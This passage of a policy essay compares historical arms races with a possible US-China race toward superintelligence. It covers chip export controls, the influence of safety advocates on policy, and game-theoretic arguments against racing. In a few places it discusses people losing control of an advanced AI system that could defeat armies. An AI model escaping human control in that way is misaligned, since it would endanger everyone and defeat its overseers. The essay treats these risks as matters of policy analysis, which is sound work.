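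Roosevelt responded by appointing a committee, which at first provided $6,000 for research. The American project became large only after a British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so the United States would probably have built the bomb without the letter, though perhaps later. Historians still disagree about how much the letter mattered.

In early 1942, the German army judged that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German research stayed small. Thomas Powers has argued that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the project, deliberately held it back. Mark Walker attributes the project's small size to the army's estimate of the time and effort required. The American project did not provoke Germany in either account, and Germany knew almost nothing about it.

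In late 1944, American investigators learned from captured papers how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because he had seen the German threat as the only justification for the work, but nearly everyone else stayed. The first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Szilard had organised a petition against using them without warning, but it had no effect.

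The project also helped a different rival. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, as Szilard had urged, and wrote to Stalin that this silence pointed to secret weapons work. Spies later passed the American design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. The espionage was a case of supply, and by his estimate it brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years.

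In 1939, nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a world in which only Hitler had one would have been worse than the one that followed, so it is too strong to say that Szilard's warning backfired. But once the government had acted on his argument, Szilard could no longer control how it was used. The project had started because of fear of Germany, but it could continue without that fear.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

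In the 1960s, the Soviet Union began building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. According to Jervis, such a defense alarms a rival when peace depends on nuclear deterrence. Each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy its cities in return. A state that could shield its cities would be free to threaten others, so a shield has the effect of an offensive weapon.

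The United States responded in part by fitting each missile with several warheads that could fly to separate targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The extra warheads could overwhelm a defence, but they also made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in known positions. If each missile carries one accurate warhead, an attacker needs at least 100 missiles to destroy the other side's 100. If each carries ten, the attacker may need as few as ten missiles, leaving it with 90. The defender knows this and may fire early.

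The two governments limited the defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted each side to small systems that could not protect a whole country. They did not ban multiple warheads, and the United States kept the MIRVs it had begun to deploy in 1970. The Soviet Union deployed its own from the mid-1970s, and American strategists began to worry that these could destroy American missiles in the ground. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when the American deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of a world with MIRVs.

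The American weapon probably had other causes besides provocation. Jervis distinguishes MIRVs, whose warheads are aimed separately, from simpler clusters of warheads that all fall on the same target. The clusters would help an attacker get past a city's defences without giving it much chance of destroying the other side's missiles. The United States already had such clusters on some of its submarines, so the choice of MIRVs suggests that planners also wanted to hit more targets. Ted Greenwood, who wrote a history of the decision, found that different groups in the American government supported MIRVs for different reasons.

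The United States might well have built MIRVs even without the Moscow system, though perhaps more slowly and against more opposition. The Soviet defence gave supporters of MIRVs a good argument. The United States kept the weapon after the 1972 treaty had removed most of that argument, which supports the view that internal pressures drove part of the race. It is less clear what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had given up MIRVs first, because neither side made a serious enough offer to find out.

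### Renouncing biological weapons

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country that had nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

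The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed many thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned the scale of the programme from defectors after 1989, and President Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

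This is strong evidence for the deterrence view, since one side held back and the other took advantage. But Soviet work on biological weapons dated from the 1920s, so American restraint did not start it. Soviet scientists also made a case for the work that did not depend on what Nixon had done. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the programme, the scientists persuaded the leadership in the early 1970s that genetic engineering offered new weapons and that their country was falling behind in biology.

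Fear may have contributed too. Some Soviet officials didn't believe that the United States had really stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this suspicion by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing programme. If he is right, American intelligence undermined a promise that the rest of the government was keeping. How much the deception influenced Soviet decisions remains uncertain.

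The renunciation failed to end the competition, but there is little sign that it increased the danger. A continuing American programme would have given Soviet scientists another argument for funding, and it could hardly have deterred a project Washington knew so little about. The United States could also tolerate the risk of Soviet cheating because it still had nuclear weapons. A state without such a deterrent would have taken a much greater risk by making the same promise.

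### NATO's missiles and the 1987 treaty

From 1976, the Soviet Union replaced old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile and more accurate and carried three warheads. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. It also decided to offer talks on limiting such missiles on both sides, which made the planned deployment partly a threat and partly a bargaining offer.

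At first, events supported the spiral view. The Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20s. Its leaders especially feared the Pershing II, one of the new American missiles, because it could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks, and Moscow announced it would move more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. That same month, a NATO exercise called Able Archer caused some alarm in Moscow. Historians disagree about whether it brought the two sides near war.

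Four years later, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases to check.

Margaret Thatcher and many in the Reagan administration believed the Soviet Union gave up its missiles because NATO had missiles to trade and had refused to back down when millions of people protested. Thomas Risse-Kappen, a German political scientist, found this explanation insufficient. He gave more weight to Gorbachev's new ideas about security, some of which came from Western arms-control experts and social democrats.

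Gorbachev agreed that the Soviet Union would destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, uses his policies as one example of how a state can show that its motives are peaceful. Montgomery argues that a state can do this safely only when others can tell attack from defence and neither has the advantage. If defence is much stronger, both aggressors and peaceful states will choose defensive arms, so a state can show its peaceful motives only by making a large concession.

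The Soviet leaders of 1979 would almost certainly have kept deploying SS-20s without NATO's decision, since they did so even after NATO threatened to respond. Gorbachev's choice is harder to guess. He wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, but he might have had trouble persuading his generals to scrap new missiles for nothing in return. A reasonable guess is that the American missiles made this particular treaty possible, but that it took a change of Soviet leadership to bring it about. The policy brought four years of added danger, and it might have seemed simply to have backfired if an older type of Soviet leader had stayed in power.

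### Where AI differs from earlier arms races

These cases are an imperfect guide to AI, partly because the dangers are different. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three. Two are familiar from earlier contests, namely that a state that races may lose to its rival and that the race may set off a war. The third is that people may lose control of AI altogether, in which case neither state wins.

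The older dangers also take new forms with AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that planes and missiles are easy to count, but tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could watch workers destroy a missile, but nobody can tell how capable a data centre's models are by looking at the building. Two governments may therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and they might go to war with each expecting to win.

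AI also fits Jervis's first condition poorly. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair or exploit them, and the research behind it looks much the same either way. Experts disagree about the second condition. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could locate hidden submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, which would recreate the problem of the 1960s in a worse form. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. Leaders may act on the belief that the attacker has an advantage whether or not it is true, as they did before 1914.

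Rendall and colleagues are less worried that one state would attack another to stop its AI programme, because the leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such complacency makes leaders less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI. A successful warning about superintelligence could therefore reduce the risk of losing control while increasing the risk of preventive war.

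The third danger changes the contest most. In an ordinary arms race, a country that gets far enough ahead can win, but Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, argued in Time in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move even for a selfish competitor. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but if one person sprints, reasoning that someone else might do so less carefully, the ice may break under them all.

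Grace also lists what we would need to know to judge whether hurrying is worthwhile, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second and how much the danger rises when another competitor speeds up. The models in the previous section differ on these same quantities.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the fact that companies and governments are racing doesn't show that racing serves their interests. People can play chess very seriously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares the race to rival cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The neighbours' behaviour is a poor reason for a city to fetch the biggest horse.

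A shared danger also makes some kinds of help to a rival worthwhile. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, even without a treaty. They cite a Cold War precedent, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker for control methods that also make AI more useful, since a permissive action link doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

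AI also differs in its costs. In Richardson's equations, expense and weariness eventually restrain both countries, because a missile in a silo earns nothing. Companies can sell access to an AI model and use the money to build the next one. As long as customers keep paying, cost restrains an AI race less than it restrained earlier races.

Even so, fear of a shared danger may not outweigh the fear of defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. During the Cold War, people said "better dead than Red" though they knew that a nuclear war could destroy both sides. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a response like Szilard's, in which people who fear that someone will build a catastrophic machine try to build a safer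 one first. She thinks they should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building one. In 1939, Szilard could not have negotiated with Hitler's government. Whether today's competitors face a rival like that depends partly on facts about China, where Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign of a race to superintelligence, and partly on what each side has heard about the other.

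## Did warnings about AI help create a race between states?

A state has no reason to race towards superintelligence until its leaders believe that somebody can build it and that coming second would be a disaster. Some of the people who did most to spread those beliefs were trying to prevent a catastrophe, but their warnings may have given governments a reason to hurry, through the route called justification.

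### How a warning becomes a reason to hurry

A warning can turn into a reason to race without anyone acting in bad faith.

1. A researcher warns that the first owner of a superintelligence could gain a lead that nobody else would ever close. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The researcher concludes that everyone should slow down, or that states should control the technology jointly.
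3. An official believes the warning but doubts that rivals will slow down. If some country is going to dominate, the official wants it to be their own.
4. A rival government sees the first country speeding up, hears the reason for it and decides that it can't afford to come second either.

Though the researcher and the official may agree completely about the technology, they disagree about whether anyone can stop the rival state, and the warning does not help settle that question.

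Warnings about superintelligence also tend to claim both that people may lose control of it and that whoever kept control could dominate the world. The first claim is a reason for restraint, but the second makes winning more valuable and can outweigh the first, as the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows. Suppose an official thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, so that building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 10%. The official puts that chance at 15%, and so would rather not build. A warning then persuades the official that the chance is 30%, but also that winning would be nine times as valuable as they had thought. Winning would now be as good as losing control would be bad, which raises the threshold to 50%, so the official wants to build despite thinking that loss of control is twice as likely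 as before.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race. They worried that developers would neglect safety and that conflict would become more likely. They thought talk of a race partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. They also looked for alternative descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation.

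If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to develop AI and speed up their own work in response, Chinese officials then have a real American effort to worry about. This is a central complaint in the Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), whose contributors think the accuracy of the arms-race description matters less than its potential to bring about a race.

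### Is China racing to superintelligence?

People disagree about whether China's government is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate. Nobody disputes that Chinese and American companies compete, or that both governments want their country to be strong in AI. But as Katzke and Futerman point out, a state can seek a general technological advantage over a rival without racing to superintelligence.

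Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 paper, concludes in "The most dangerous fiction", first circulated in 2025, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer statement of this view, according to which the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and many who promote the story of a Chinese race profit from it through investments or lighter regulation.

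Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the argument with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in "When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper. Lu summarised it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on advertisements, testimony to Congress, company submissions, Chinese policy documents and comments from China specialists. Such evidence can show who used the story, when and what they wanted, but it is less useful for finding out whether officials would have acted differently without the story.

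Lu argues that China has other priorities, citing government policy and company funding. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt to build AGI on the American model would require. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

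Many prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, think a truly general AI would have to interact with the physical world. Rendall and colleagues add that AI development in the two countries lacks the secrecy and strict controls of the nuclear arms race.

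There is also evidence that the race is real. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country to exploring ways of developing general AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan of investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Writing for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers.

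Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks in English translation. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful system more than one that outthinks everyone. A company's ambitions may also differ from its government's, although American companies too announced AGI as a goal years before officials in Washington took much interest.

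The evidence against a race also has weaknesses. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. But a country that couldn't get enough chips would spend less on giant models whether or not its leaders wanted to race. A government could also run a secret programme that its public plans don't mention, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

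The public record contains signs of Chinese interest in superintelligence, but no sign of a crash programme to build it. It is therefore fair to call the claim that Beijing is already racing towards lasting world dominance "fiction", but the word is too strong for the claim that it might start doing so.

### From research institutes to the White House

The idea that governments could control AI by controlling computer chips came partly from people who worried about safety. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, credits AI alignment researchers with popularising it. These researchers work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Bostrom had written about when developers should share their research, and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI drew attention to computing power. The concern at first was misuse by anyone,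 but in Triolo's account it narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to the risk that China would misuse AI or reach AGI first.

Much of the work on China came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy funds efforts to reduce catastrophic risks, among other causes, and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues wrote their model of an AI race.

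WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes what happened next, based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. In February 2020, Tarun Chhabra of CSET and a co-author recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate their exports of leading AI chips to China. In April, Saif Khan and a co-author proposed controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies. In August, Ben Buchanan warned that the United States was running out of time to restrict China's access to computing power.

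All three then worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, as did Matheny. In 2022, Chhabra and Matheny told the new head of export controls, Alan Estevez, that they were planning something big. That September, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced that the United States would keep as large a lead in chips as possible, instead of trying to stay only a generation or two ahead. In October, the administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips.

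Fear of superintelligence was only one of the motives. Some former officials told WIRED that they had AGI explicitly in mind, or feared that a powerful AI could help build a better one and leave every competitor behind. Others were thinking of propaganda, hacking and biological weapons. Still others were worried about things that had little to do with AI, such as reports that a Chinese supercomputer was helping the army develop hypersonic missiles.

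After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more of the safety movement's vocabulary entered policy discussions. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Together, these ideas made delay look dangerous, because a country that waited for clearer evidence might already have lost by the time it acted.

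Open Philanthropy also paid for people to advise the government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute, which placed such fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused effective altruist think tanks of using their access to promote a hawkish policy.

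The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records that the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law. Matheny hired Buchanan under an arrangement that let Georgetown keep paying his salary while the government reimbursed it. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the chip controls. The newspaper itself warns that such ties don't show that donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules, had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and had worked throughout his career for both American leadership in AI and safe technology.

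Buchanan's answer seems to weaken the claim that officials misused a safety argument, because he saw staying ahead of China and making AI safe as parts of one aim. In The Cipher Brief (2024), he says that the same people wrote the administration's AI policies and that he considers the policies consistent. Those policies included a safety order that required AI companies to report to the government, so a full account of the network's influence would have to include such safeguards as well as its effect on the rivalry.

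The critics also have a funding tie. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre that employs Lu as a resident journalist. Transformer discloses this in the article, and its editor, Hashim, co-wrote the paper. The foundation has therefore funded both some of the work that led to the China policy and some of the criticism of it. This makes it less likely that its funding secures support for a single position. However, the article places most of the blame on the technology industry rather than the foundation's grantees, and readers still have reason to check that division.

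### The argument turns against regulation

Once politicians accepted that the United States was in a race, opponents of regulation could cite that race as a reason not to regulate. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to tell their representatives the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main published objection was that it applied to the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked.

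The argument also became more common in Washington. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It also describes how OpenAI opposed restrictions on using copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its contest with China. OpenAI's submission on President Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every proposal.

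Trump revoked Biden's safety order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited the model as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order. In July, the administration published its Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race", which proposed removing regulatory barriers and discouraging US states from regulating AI.

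By then, the race argument had lost much of its connection to superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, argued that the United States would win by selling its technology abroad, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls for the same purpose. Because the race argument could support both selling chips and withholding them, it did little to determine what the government did. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described a political habit in Washington that worked for many causes besides AI, saying you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

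In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In 2025, for example, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that the race is real, asks whether deregulation would make a country safer, and finds that the case for it depends on three assumptions.

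- A lead must last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Regulation must slow innovation significantly. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, though much of the research he relies on concerns environmental law.
- Getting ahead without safeguards must improve national security. He expects it instead to spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

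The evidence on lasting leads may not convince an official who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly and thinks a lead of a few months, at the right moment, is enough. Abiri's objection is stronger against people who regard AI as an ordinary, if important, technology, which is how several of Trump's advisers describe it.

Both sides have since put money into elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It raised over $100 million for the 2026 elections to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that might help China gain superiority. Meta has launched two similar committees that focus on state politics. On the safety side, former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First to support candidates who favour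 safeguards, and Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026. Public First also favours chip controls, so voters hear about competition with China from both sides.

The industry's committees appeared after safety advocates had campaigned for SB 1047 and similar state laws. Those campaigns may have mobilised a richer opponent that now uses the race argument more widely. But companies commonly lobby against rules that would cost them money, and advocates could have avoided that opposition only by proposing no rules, which would have meant giving up their aim.

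### Would officials have raced anyway?

American restrictions on Chinese technology began before people from CSET joined the White House. In 2019, the first Trump administration cut the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei off from American suppliers, officially for violating sanctions on Iran. In 2020, it extended the restrictions to foreign-made products that relied on American technology, a legal method the Biden administration later used for AI chips. It also restricted China's leading chipmaker and worked with the Netherlands to limit sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. According to WIRED, worries about the Chinese army, human rights and fair trade were enough to justify these steps without any vision of advanced AI.

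Officials and companies were also describing AI as a contest well before most of them had heard safety arguments. China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, and American defence contractors immediately compared the challenge to the space race. The same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that he had been making a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* attributes much of the cold-war language to state actors and commentators who treat AI as a security matter.

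People can also move easily from believing that a technology is powerful to believing that their country must have it first. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) history of Biden's China strategy reports that officials expected great advantages for whichever country first mastered AI, quantum computing or advanced biotechnology. Nobody had spent years warning them that quantum computers might take control of the world, so if they thought this way about quantum computing, they may not have needed a theory of superintelligence to think the same way about AI.

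Estevez gave perhaps the clearest answer from inside the government when he told WIRED that military planners would prefer to face a Chinese adversary that lagged behind, whether or not a turning point in AI was coming.

These facts make it unlikely that the warnings created the rivalry, but they could still have made it broader or more urgent. Some evidence suggests they did. The officials from CSET had proposed restrictions before entering government, and former colleagues credit Chhabra's skill and determination with making the chip strategy happen. The White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. Earlier governments had tried to stay a fixed distance ahead in chips. The new aim of an unlimited lead fits the belief that AI could bring a permanent advantage, but it also fits ordinary military caution, so we can't tell from the aim alone which of the two persuaded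 Sullivan.

Historians could separate the effect of the warnings from that of the accompanying rivalry if they had memos from 2021 and 2022. If officials changed their minds after reading about decisive strategic advantage, or if drafts became stricter when those arguments were added, that would be evidence that the warnings had influence. If the Commerce Department or the Pentagon was already preparing similar controls for military reasons, the warnings probably brought the policy forward by months or broadened it. The records the Washington Examiner obtained show who hired whom, but not what convinced the president.

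The change of US government in 2025 offers a rough test of the warnings' influence. Many of the people who had brought safety ideas into the White House left, and several of their successors denied that AGI was near, but talk of a race still increased. That increase therefore didn't depend on officials believing the warnings, though the new administration inherited a rivalry that its predecessor had already intensified.

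It is harder to find out how the talk affected China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is only one remark, but it concerns the step in the argument that has the least evidence, where the rival hears the reason for hurrying and adopts it.

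## Do chip controls and the pursuit of a lead slow a rival or spur it?

Some people who fear an AI race still want their own side to win it. They argue that a developer with a large enough lead can slow down and be careful without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to take over AI research at some point and then improve very quickly, which would make it much harder to control. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead for extra safety work, but a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. He therefore wants the United States to protect its laboratories from spies, build up its computing power and offer China a deal once the American lead is beyond doubt.

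Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related plan, which he calls an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same terms. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They observe that such plans give the Chinese and Russian governments a clear reason to fear for their security.

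### When can a developer spend its lead?

If the extra safety work on a new system takes six months, a developer nine months ahead can do all of it and still finish first. But if the developer has misjudged its lead, perhaps because its rival has hidden its progress, and is only five months ahead, it will lose the race by doing all the work. A developer that fears this may cut the work short even when its lead really is nine months. The lead must therefore be longer than the safety work takes, and the developer must know roughly how long its lead is.

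Theft threatens both conditions, because a rival that copies a finished model can catch up immediately. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand the most determined operations by well-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and the paper argues that a few months of quick fixes would be unlikely to raise them to level four or five.

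The holder of a lead must also choose to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that can see how far behind the runner-up is takes as much care as its lead allows. But that leader is a single team, while several companies share the American lead over China. If the best of them were twelve months ahead of its Chinese rivals but one month ahead of its nearest American competitor, it could slow down by only one month before that competitor caught up, unless the government made all the American companies slow down together. Aschenbrenner expects the government to bring the work into one national project, which would remove the competition at home but give foreign governments a single project to fear.

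### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman build their case against such a project on the assumptions of the people who want it. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. States understand this, and they put their own survival first.
3. A state that sees a rival's project nearing completion therefore sees a threat to its survival. It has a reason to attack the project while it still can, which could start a war between nuclear powers.
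4. AI would give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. Sudden improvement leaves the least time to learn how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it.
5. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army. Even a successful American project could therefore end the democracy it was meant to defend.
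6. Informed states would therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and they would race only if they expected others to.

Katzke and Futerman reject three reasons why a rival might not attack a superintelligence project. If the rival did not grasp what superintelligence meant, they argue, the United States would have no reason to race. The project would also be hard to keep secret, because it would need huge data centres. And if the rival expects to win, it must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

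That last point is their strongest reply to Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough to use for safety work is also long enough to alarm the country that is behind. Spying doesn't solve this problem either. The lead disappears if the rival's spies can steal the technology, and otherwise the rival may turn to force.

### How tightly do the premises hold together?

Some of these links are weaker than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A state might race against a rival that does not yet understand superintelligence because it expects the rival to understand later. This plan is consistent, but it works only if the rival stays unaware until the end, and a huge project could well alert it.

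The claim that a decisive advantage requires sudden progress is also questionable. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that a leader might pull away gradually. They think this is less likely because rivals would see it coming and intervene, and because knowledge would spread across borders. Their argument about losing control therefore depends partly on their arguments about war and theft. If a country could secure its laboratories and keep chips from its rival, it might build a decisive lead slowly enough to stay in control of its AI, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope for. But a system that can defeat armies would be just as dangerous if people did lose control of it, however slowly it was built.

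The fifth step does not fit well with the second. A state that cared only about survival might accept dictatorship at home to avoid foreign domination, and some leaders would welcome more power. The threat to democracy is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but a weaker reason to expect governments to avoid one.

Katzke and Futerman also give two very different accounts of how much trust restraint requires. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, the expected payoff is 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so restraint is better when p is above about 11%.

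In another example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It builds because it considers both outcomes equally bad. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build it. Both cases are stag hunts, but weak evidence of restraint would be enough in the first, while the second would require a very good inspection system. Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be "far from perfect" holds for their table but not for their example.

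### How much of the case rests on cooperation?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar case in *Against racing to AGI*, but start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one at a time. The last column follows from their numbers.

| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | When is restraint better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never |
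| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Doubt the winner's prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never, though the two are equal if the rival is certain to restrain |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | If the rival restrains with a probability above one third |

The dangers include misuse, preventive war and a gradual handover of power to AI, which would all remain even after developers can make AI follow their intentions. Many of the remedies are political and take time. A race also weakens safety research. A test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from holding the model back. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

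Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a state dominate its rivals, because a slight lead may not be enough. The state might need AI many steps ahead of theirs, and rivals can steal its models, sabotage its data centres or imitate its advances more cheaply than it can make them. Extremely rapid self-improvement by AI might produce a large enough gap, but it would also make human control of the resulting AI less likely.

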